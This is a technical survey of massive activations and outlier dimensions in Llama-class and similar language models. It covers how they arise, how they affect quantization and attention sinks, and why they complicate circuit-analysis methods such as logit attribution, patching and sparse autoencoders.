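# Massive activations and outlier dimensions in Llama-class language models as obstacles to circuit analysis

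## The residual stream and three ways of tracing a circuit

Massive activations are a few values inside a transformer language model that are thousands of times larger than the values around them. Sun, Chen and colleagues named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) and loosely defined an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. They occur in Meta's openly downloadable Llama models, in Mistral's models and in many others, mostly at the first token of the text. Quantization researchers had earlier described outlier features, which are coordinates that are moderately large at many tokens. Both affect circuit analysis, which means working out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. Researchers developed much of the toolkit for circuit analysis on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model, and now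 apply it to models built like Llama.

### A running sum

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. In Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, which can change it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel, since all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

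Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, using several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. It scores the query against the keys, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that the outputs of the heads add, so an analyst can treat every head as a separate contributor to the stream.

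The feed-forward block, often called the MLP, processes each token separately. In Llama, it computes two linear projections of its input, passes one through a smooth nonlinearity, multiplies the result by the other, coordinate by coordinate, and projects the product back to the width of the residual stream.

Neither block takes the stream as it is. Llama-class models use pre-normalization: they rescale a copy of the stream before each block and leave the stream itself alone. Let $H_i$ hold the streams of all tokens, one per row, at the input of block $i$, and let $F_i$ be what the block computes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step, and then the same step unrolled back to the embeddings $H_1$, as

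$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i)), \qquad H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(H_j)).$$

Circuit analysis depends on the running sum in the second equation. After the last block, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, measured in nats.

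GPT-2 and Llama differ in the normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \quad \mu=\frac1d\sum_k x_k, \quad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2+\epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\gamma$ a learned scale for each coordinate, $\beta$ a learned bias, $\odot$ multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama uses RMSNorm, which neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias:

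$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho}\odot\gamma, \qquad \rho=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k x_k^2+\epsilon}.$$

For the vector (1, 2, 3, 6), ignoring learned parameters, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 3, divides by 1.87 and returns roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). RMSNorm divides by 3.54 and returns roughly (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Adding 10 to all four numbers would change the RMSNorm result but not the LayerNorm result.

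Most steps of layer normalization are harmless to an analyst. The mean subtraction, the scales and the bias are linear operations, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that one can fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division has to stay, because the divisor is a single number computed from all the coordinates of the residual stream at each token.

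### What a circuit is

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The standard example is the circuit they found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 nats on average. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

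Work on newer models follows the same pattern, though the circuits are less compact. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that pair sentences with made-up labels. For example, a complaint about cold soup is labeled "bar" and a sentence about a pleasant evening is labeled "foo". After a dozen such lines, the model has to label a new sentence. They found about ninety heads that retrieve the right label, none of which is necessary by itself.

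### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a token's output score into the contributions that each component writes straight to the output. It follows from the running sum. Suppose the final stream is $x=e+\sum_i a_i+\sum_l m_l$, where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ the output of head $i$ and $m_l$ the output of feed-forward block $l$. Let $w$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of a correct token $y$ and a wrong one $y'$, multiplied by the scales $\gamma$ of the final normalization. In a model with RMSNorm,

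$$\mathrm{logit}(y)-\mathrm{logit}(y')=\frac{w\cdot x}{\rho}=\frac{w\cdot e}{\rho}+\sum_i\frac{w\cdot a_i}{\rho}+\sum_l\frac{w\cdot m_l}{\rho}.$$

Each term in the expanded sum is one component's contribution. In Qwen3-4B, on prompts with twelve examples, the correct label led the wrong one by a margin of 0.68 nats, which makes it about twice as likely. Gao and Gao split this margin by depth. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed 0.66 nats and attention in layers 21–29 contributed 0.14, while the late feed-forward blocks reduced it by 0.11. The contributions summed to the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

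This kind of accounting gives credit to whichever component wrote something last. The heads in layers 21–29 fetch the label, but most of the credit goes to later heads that pass it on.

The method also holds $\rho$ fixed at its value from the full run. Removing a component would change $\rho$ as well as the sum, so removing one with a share of 0.2 nats would not necessarily lower the total by 0.2 nats, even if the other components' outputs stayed the same. Baroni and colleagues compared the share with the effect of removal for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average true effect.

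### Activation patching and ablation

Attribution calculates contributions from a single run, while activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with its value from another and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which has three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the internal values. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but substitutes one stored value from the clean run, such as the output of one head or the whole residual stream at one token and layer. If the model outputs "Paris" again, that value matters for the answer.

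To put a number on it, let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalized logit difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The normalized logit difference is 1 when the patch fully restores the clean behaviour and 0 when it has no effect. In an invented example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch has restored 6/8, or 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric to probabilities because the residual stream is a sum and, ignoring normalization, each term contributes additively to the logit difference. A 2-nat increase in the logit difference, however, can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting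 probability.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those values are enough to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour needs the clean values. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires both head A and head B, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it.

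The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the result. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping the words. When Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words.

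Ablation is the blunter relative of patching. It overwrites a component's output in a clean run to find out what breaks, and its variants differ in what goes in:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's value from a run on a different prompt, which makes it the same thing as noising.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Mean ablation, however, can give different results depending on which prompts are averaged. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads of Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of all the others at the final position with averages from general text. The margin on one set of labels fell from +1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping random heads gave −0.83, so the test did not distinguish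 the circuit from a random selection. When the replacement values came from matching prompts instead, a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, and random sets did far worse.

### Sparse autoencoders and the first principal component

Heads and blocks are coarse units. A model may also represent more concepts than its stream has coordinates, by giving each concept a direction of its own and using only a few directions at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set out to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic version computes

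$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{pre}},$$

and training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Each entry of $z$ measures how strongly a feature is active, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activity, which keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with TopK, which enforces sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

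Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in a small Pythia model that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream lowered the logit for "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's", more than any other.

Reconstruction quality is only a proxy for whether an SAE has found the directions the model uses. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. A second kind of test runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction and evaluates its predictions, but the choice of baseline can make the results look better than they are. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% corresponds to the damage from removing the stream entirely. Yet GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model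 trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Variance has a direction as well as a size. The first principal component, PC1, is the single direction along which a set of activations varies most. With $\bar x$ as the mean activation, PC1 and its share of the total variance are

$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\mathbb E\big[(v^\top(x-\bar x))^2\big], \qquad w_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(v_1^\top(x-\bar x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\|x-\bar x\|^2}.$$

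If activations had two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, PC1 would lie along the first and $w_1$ would be 0.9. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses $w_1$ to measure how far one direction dominates an SAE's training data. Delisle and Tan rank the SAE's features by ablation, counting a feature as important if setting it to zero makes the model's predictions much worse.

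### What the tools take for granted

All three methods work best if magnitude is a rough guide to importance and no coordinate of the residual stream is special. The argument for the second condition is that the model computes the same function in different coordinates if we rotate the stream and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This also holds with RMSNorm, once its scales are folded into the next matrix, because rotation does not change a vector's length. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reported that individual coordinates do stand out in trained models, but much of the toolkit still treats them alike.

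The first idea, that magnitude indicates importance, is more of a working habit. Direct logit attribution ranks components by the size of what they write along $w$. An SAE's squared error penalizes a 10% miss on a value of 10 as much as losing a value of 1 entirely. Patching relies on magnitude least, since it measures importance at the output, but its noise variant adds noise of the same width to every coordinate, which is reasonable only if the coordinates have similar ranges.

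Activations in the residual stream of Llama-2-7B differ greatly in magnitude. For one short sentence, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the median magnitude at a middle layer was 0.2, while the largest was about 2,600, or roughly 13,000 times the median.

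## 2021 to 2023: large dimensions, quantization failures and attention sinks

Researchers encountered unusually large coordinates years before Sun and colleagues measured them in Llama-2, mostly while working on other problems. Computational linguists found that a few coordinates determined the result when they compared word vectors. Engineers compressing models to eight bits found that a few coordinates severely degraded the compressed models. In 2023, a group trying to run chatbots on text of unlimited length found that Llama-2 broke down once it lost access to the first few tokens.

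### Rogue dimensions

A common way to measure how alike two words are inside a language model is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh had reported a puzzling result: in the last layer of GPT-2, any two words were almost perfectly similar. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the coordinates responsible. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could split it much as direct logit attribution splits a logit. For $n$ random pairs of vectors $u$ and $v$, coordinate $i$ contributes on average

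$$CC_i=\frac1n\sum_{(u,v)}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and the contributions of all coordinates add up to the average similarity.

A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. Suppose two vectors each have 768 coordinates. One coordinate is 50 in both, and the other 767 are unrelated random numbers of typical size 1. The cosine similarity is then about 2,500/(2,500 + 767), or 0.77, although the vectors have only that one value in common.

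GPT-2 small behaves much like this. Timkey and van Schijndel ran it on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia and compared 500,000 random pairs. In layer 11 the average similarity was 0.640, and three of the 768 coordinates supplied about 81% of it. In layer 12 the average was 0.885, and the top three supplied 97%. In Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors without context, the top three supplied 8%. Timkey and van Schijndel called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. They found that these coordinates also drive the differences between pairs, since the other 765 alone explained only 23% of the variation in layer 12's similarities.

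Similarity also depended on position. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of tokens that each came first in their text had an average similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. The average for tokens elsewhere was 0.623.

The rogue dimensions that dominated similarity in GPT-2's final layer had almost no effect on the predicted words when Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero, one at a time, in one of the last four layers. To correct the similarity measure, they standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word pairs, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. The rogue dimensions had been hiding word meaning that earlier studies had concluded was lost in the late layers.

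In the same year, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported what looks like the opposite in *BERT Busters*. They studied BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words and apply LayerNorm after each block, so the learned scales and biases act directly on the layer's output. In RoBERTa, one of these relatives, zeroing the scale and bias of one outlier coordinate in all 12 layers (24 numbers) raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Zeroing two outlier coordinates raised it to 7.85, while zeroing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.00. They saw a similar effect in GPT-2.

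The two results are compatible, because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate in one late layer and Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed it throughout the network. A coordinate can matter a great deal in the middle of a network but hardly at all at the end. Fine-tuning can also compensate for a disabled coordinate. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both of BERT-base's outliers after fine-tuning it on a task, scores fell by up to 44 points. When they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 3 points.

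Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that a token's value in the outlier coordinates correlates with how common the token is in the training data. It also correlates with a "vertical" attention pattern, in which most tokens attend to the same frequent token, such as BERT's separator marker. To test whether token frequency was the cause, they trained three small BERT models on differently prepared text. In the standard version, removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, from 79.6% to 66.9%. In a version where random rare tokens replaced many of the common ones, accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

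The third version had about a tenth as many separators, yet the worst outlier mattered even more, with accuracy falling from 79.2% to 47.4% without it. Separator frequency therefore cannot be the only cause. The experiment supports little more than frequency being one contributing cause, because each condition had only one training run and the scrambled text also produced a weaker model.

### One large value in eight bits

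Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. The simplest 8-bit scheme, absmax, maps the largest magnitude in a block of numbers to 127 and rounds everything else to a whole number on the same scale:

$$q_i=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

To recover an approximate value, the computer multiplies $q_i$ by the step size, $\max_j|x_j|/127$, which depends only on the largest number in the block. The table shows what four ordinary values become as that number grows.

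| Original value | Largest is 2 | Largest is 60 | Largest is 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.80 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 0 |

If the largest value is 2,600, about the size in Llama-2-7B, the quantization step is 20.5 and values below about 10 in magnitude round to zero. In practice the damage is milder because quantizers usually round the inputs of matrix multiplications, which normalization has already rescaled. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found values in the thousands before normalization in LLaMA-7B, and smaller but still significant outliers after it.

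Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, showed that absmax quantization harmed a 13-billion-parameter model much more than a 2.7-billion one. Quantization raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) from 14.43 to 15.11 in the 2.7-billion model and from 12.45 to 19.08 in the 13-billion model. After quantization, the 13-billion model performed worse than the 6.7-billion one.

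They traced the failure to outlier features, which they defined as coordinates that reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. GPT-2 small had a single outlier feature, with values around −7. The work did not single out massive activations because a value that appears only at the first of 2,048 tokens does not meet the 6% threshold, however large it is.

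Setting the outlier features to zero, at most seven coordinates, raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers spread abruptly to all layers as models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters. However, the number of outliers increased smoothly as perplexity fell, so no particular model size was a threshold.

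Giving each token its own scale does not solve the problem, because most tokens carry the outliers. Their fix was to split the multiplication. If $O$ is the set of coordinates with a value above 6, the product of activations $X$ and weights $W$ becomes

$$XW\approx\underbrace{\sum_{h\in O}X_{h}W_{h}}_{\text{16-bit}}+\underbrace{S\cdot\sum_{h\notin O}\hat X_{h}\hat W_{h}}_{\text{8-bit}},$$

where hats mark rounded numbers and $S$ converts them back to their original scale. More than 99.9% of the values stay in 8 bits, and the 13-billion-parameter model returned to a perplexity of 12.45.

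The split is awkward for hardware, so Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, sought to keep everything in 8 bits. They reported that the outliers were about 100 times as large as a typical activation, which leaves an ordinary coordinate only two or three of the 256 available levels. In OPT-66B, a model from Meta, using a separate scale for each token gave an average accuracy of 32.9% on four benchmarks, against 69.5% without quantization. Using a separate scale for each coordinate gave 69.4%, but fast 8-bit hardware routines do not support per-coordinate scales.

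SmoothQuant gets a similar effect by moving the difficulty into the weights. It divides coordinate $j$ of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. The factor is

$$s_j=\frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}},$$

usually with $\alpha=0.5$. If a coordinate's activations reach 64 and its weights reach 0.25, then $s_j=8/0.5=16$, and both now peak at 4.

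The method computes its factors in advance from sample texts, so it works best when a coordinate is about equally large at every token. This was roughly true of the outlier features of 2022, but it is not true of massive activations. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) describes how, at 4 bits, a spike at one token inflates the factor for its coordinate, and dividing ordinary tokens by that factor makes their values so small that they are lost in rounding. Later quantizers therefore use rotations. The survey *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes Hadamard transforms, which are fixed rotations that spread each outlier over all the coordinates, with a matching change to the weights that cancels the rotation.

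### The first token as an attention sink

A chatbot keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in a cache, which grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory but eventually discards the first token. Guangxuan Xiao, who had led the SmoothQuant work, tested this method with Tian and colleagues in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping only the last 1,024 in the cache. Perplexity rose to 5,158, a level at which the model no longer predicts text usefully.

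Keeping the first four tokens along with the last 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues also plotted the average attention in Llama-2-7B and found that, after the first two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token. They named such tokens attention sinks.

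They argue that because softmax weights must add up to one, a head must still assign that weight to some tokens even when no earlier token matches its query well. The first token is well suited to receive this weight because every later token can attend to it.

This also explains the collapse. Suppose the first token receives 90% of a head's attention and then drops out of the cache. The other tokens' scores stay the same, but their softmax weights must now add up to one, so each becomes ten times larger. A head that was adding very little to the residual stream now adds a lot, and this happens in most layers at once.

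The effect varied in size between models. Without the first tokens, perplexity on a larger set of books was 3,360 for Llama-2-7B, 460 for MPT-7B, 22 for Pythia-12B and 18 for Falcon-7B. Restoring one token was enough for the last three, but Llama-2-7B needed about four, with perplexity falling from 11.88 with one to 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 used several tokens as attention sinks because its training texts did not all start with the same token. Its developers had added the BOS token before cutting documents into chunks, so most chunks started with an arbitrary token.

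They tested the idea by training models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49 with one initial token kept and 18.05 with two. A second model, trained with the same learned placeholder at the start of every text, reached 18.01 with only the placeholder kept, and keeping more tokens did not help. Without the placeholder, its perplexity was 1,235, so training with one dedicated sink had made the model more dependent on that single token.

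Xiao and colleagues noted the resemblance to earlier observations about quantization outliers, but they did not look at the residual stream of the sink tokens. Researchers learned only in 2024 that these tokens also carry the massive activations.

### A residual stream with preferred axes

Interpretability researchers were puzzled by what the outlier features represent and why they line up with single coordinates. The second question prompted Elhage and colleagues' 2023 experiments on privileged bases, whose coordinate axes differ from arbitrary directions. By the rotation argument, a large feature should point in a random direction and put roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of its magnitude into each of the $d$ coordinates, or about 3% each in a model with 1,280 coordinates.

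In their own 200-million-parameter model of that width, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates per layer that exceeded 6 somewhere in a large batch of text. They also wanted a measure without an arbitrary threshold, and chose kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ over its coordinates,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

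The coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of many such features looks Gaussian too. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the expected value is 3 if no axis is special. If one coordinate is much larger than all the others, the kurtosis approaches $d$. A kurtosis well above 3 shows that some axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out.

The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues measured them along randomly rotated axes, it fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts. They then considered the possible causes.

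LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, since its mean subtraction and its separate scale for each dimension depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector and so does not depend on that choice. The model performed as well as before, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

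Another suspect was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might pay to keep large features in coordinates of their own. Rotating the weights of the finished model changed its loss by a tiny amount, much less than a change of random seed. That cleared the finished model but not its training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks:

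- With a shared rotation, every block reads from the stream through the same rotation and writes back through its inverse. All blocks thus compute along one set of axes, and the stream uses another.
- With independent rotations, each read and each write has its own rotation, so no two blocks work along the same axes.

Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream itself was almost exactly 3 in both. On the blocks' side of the rotation, the tails were about as heavy as in the original model when the rotation was shared, but slight when the rotations were independent. So the outliers follow the axes along which the blocks compute, and they grow large only when many blocks use the same axes.

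The remaining possible cause was the training algorithm. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Plain gradient descent moves weights in proportion to the gradient. If two weights have a gradient of (3, 0.3), gradient descent moves the first ten times as far as the second, whichever axes are used for the calculation. Adam's step depends on the axes. In the original axes, its first step moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). If one rotates the axes by 45 degrees, computes Adam's first step there and rotates back, the direction is (1, 0).

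Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely remaining cause. They did not treat this as proven, because they had reached it by elimination and a mechanism nobody had thought of could still be responsible.

### Later tests of the case against Adam

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, which has no preferred axes. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout with SGD. They considered the question settled, at least for models of that size. However, SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

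That drawback is a reason to doubt that the preferred axes are just a nuisance. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained a 124-million-parameter transformer less well when its entire parameter space was rotated. The rotations used by Elhage and colleagues had not hurt performance, but they changed only the axes between the blocks and the residual stream. Adam seems to benefit from the ordinary axes of the weights, even if outliers in the stream do not contribute to that benefit.

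A larger set of experiments, reported by Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *From Attention to Activation*, complicates that conclusion. They built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient before computing Adam's averages and rotates the resulting step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can attend to nothing. Because they measured kurtosis separately for the first token, their results show what each change affects. The numbers below are averages over layers for models of about 130 million parameters.

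| Training setup | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama-2, first token | Llama-2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Adam | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1, Adam | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| Softmax, OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2 model, changing the optimizer removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but left the first token almost as extreme as before. In the Llama-2 model, this change had no effect by itself, and only the combination worked in both models.

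Normalization also affected outliers. In a shorter series of GPT-2 runs, OrthoAdam with softmax-1 reduced kurtosis to 3.0 when the model used RMSNorm with a single scale, but kurtosis was 381 with a separate scale for each coordinate, as in Llama. This is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues, who removed the separate scales but kept Adam and still found outliers. Adam and separate scales both create preferred axes, and apparently either can produce outliers without the other.

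Kaul and colleagues still call adaptive optimizers the primary cause, citing SGD runs with a kurtosis of 3 to 5, but those runs also used softmax-1 and a single scale. *S2D*, a 2026 paper on quantization, goes further and treats outlier magnitudes as preventable artifacts of AdamW, the common variant of Adam. Evidence from small models makes that plausible for outlier features at ordinary tokens. However, changing the optimizer while keeping the usual softmax made little difference at the first token, where Llama's massive activations mostly occur.

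## 2024: massive activations measured in Llama and Mistral

In 2024, Sun and colleagues looked for the largest individual values in the residual stream, whereas earlier quantization research had counted coordinates that are large at many tokens. They ran short sentences through several models and recorded every token's residual stream at a middle layer. In Llama-2-7B, each sentence produced about 40,000 values, at most four of which were massive activations.

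The table lists the largest activation magnitudes in three models. Mixtral-8x7B, from Mistral, has eight feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses two of them for each token.

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Top 1% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

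The fifth value in Llama-2-7B is not massive by Sun and colleagues' definition because, although it exceeds 100, it is only about 800 times the median rather than 1,000. The exact threshold hardly matters for Llama-2-13B, where the values drop from 781 to 51. Mixtral has no such gap, and its fifth value is almost exactly 1,000 times the median, so a slightly different threshold would change the count.

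Massive activations vary widely in size between models. Raman and colleagues measured maxima of about 300 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 9,000 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In Google's Gemma 3 models, some exceed the largest value that the standard 16-bit floating-point format can represent, about 65,500.

### Fixed coordinates and a sudden start

Sun and colleagues ran the models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. Each model's massive activations always appeared in the same few coordinates, its spike dimensions. These are 1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in Llama-2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral. Mistral-7B also has a spike dimension at 2070, so Sun and colleagues suggested that Mistral had built Mixtral from that model. In 2023, another group had found that zeroing an unusually large normalization weight at coordinate 2100 of Llama-2-13B badly damaged the model.

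Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations appear abruptly rather than building up gradually over many layers. In Llama-2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They first appear at layer 4 of 40 in Llama-2-13B, at layer 9 in Llama-2-70B and at layer 2 in Mistral-7B. Later work traced them to the output of one or two early feed-forward blocks, and late blocks cancel that output.

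In Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models, the values keep growing with depth instead of reaching this plateau, as Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. These models normalize each block's output as well as its input, and Owen and colleagues suspect this causes the continued growth.

### Which tokens carry them

Sun and colleagues sorted models into three classes by their spike tokens, the tokens whose residual streams carry massive activations:

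- In Llama-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token is a spike token.
- In Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the first full stop or line break is a spike token too.
- In Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B and Microsoft's Phi-2, the spike tokens also include other delimiters and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

In Llama-2-7B, a text without a full stop or line break has only two massive activations, both at the first token. In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations mostly come early in a long text. Llama-2-70B has massive activations at some but not all number tokens, such as the "2" in a year.

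Whether the first token becomes a spike token depends much more on its position than on which token it is. In their 2026 paper, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 99.65% of them became spike tokens. In that model and six others, most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

The classes also depend on the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, which many tokenizers place before the text. Sun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. When they added it, the locations stayed the same in Llama-2-7B and 13B, but some of Mixtral's massive activations moved to the new token. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) describes a clearer case in Mistral-7B. In its example without a BOS token, the first full stop had massive activations and the first token had none. With a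 BOS token in front, the massive activations moved from the full stop to the BOS token. With the BOS token inserted after the full stop instead, both the full stop and the BOS token had them.

Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only when Owen and colleagues included the BOS token. These models also predict text much worse without it. Gemma-7B's perplexity on WikiText was 6.40 with the token and about 300 million without it. An analyst who omits the token may therefore find no massive activations, but only because the model is no longer working normally.

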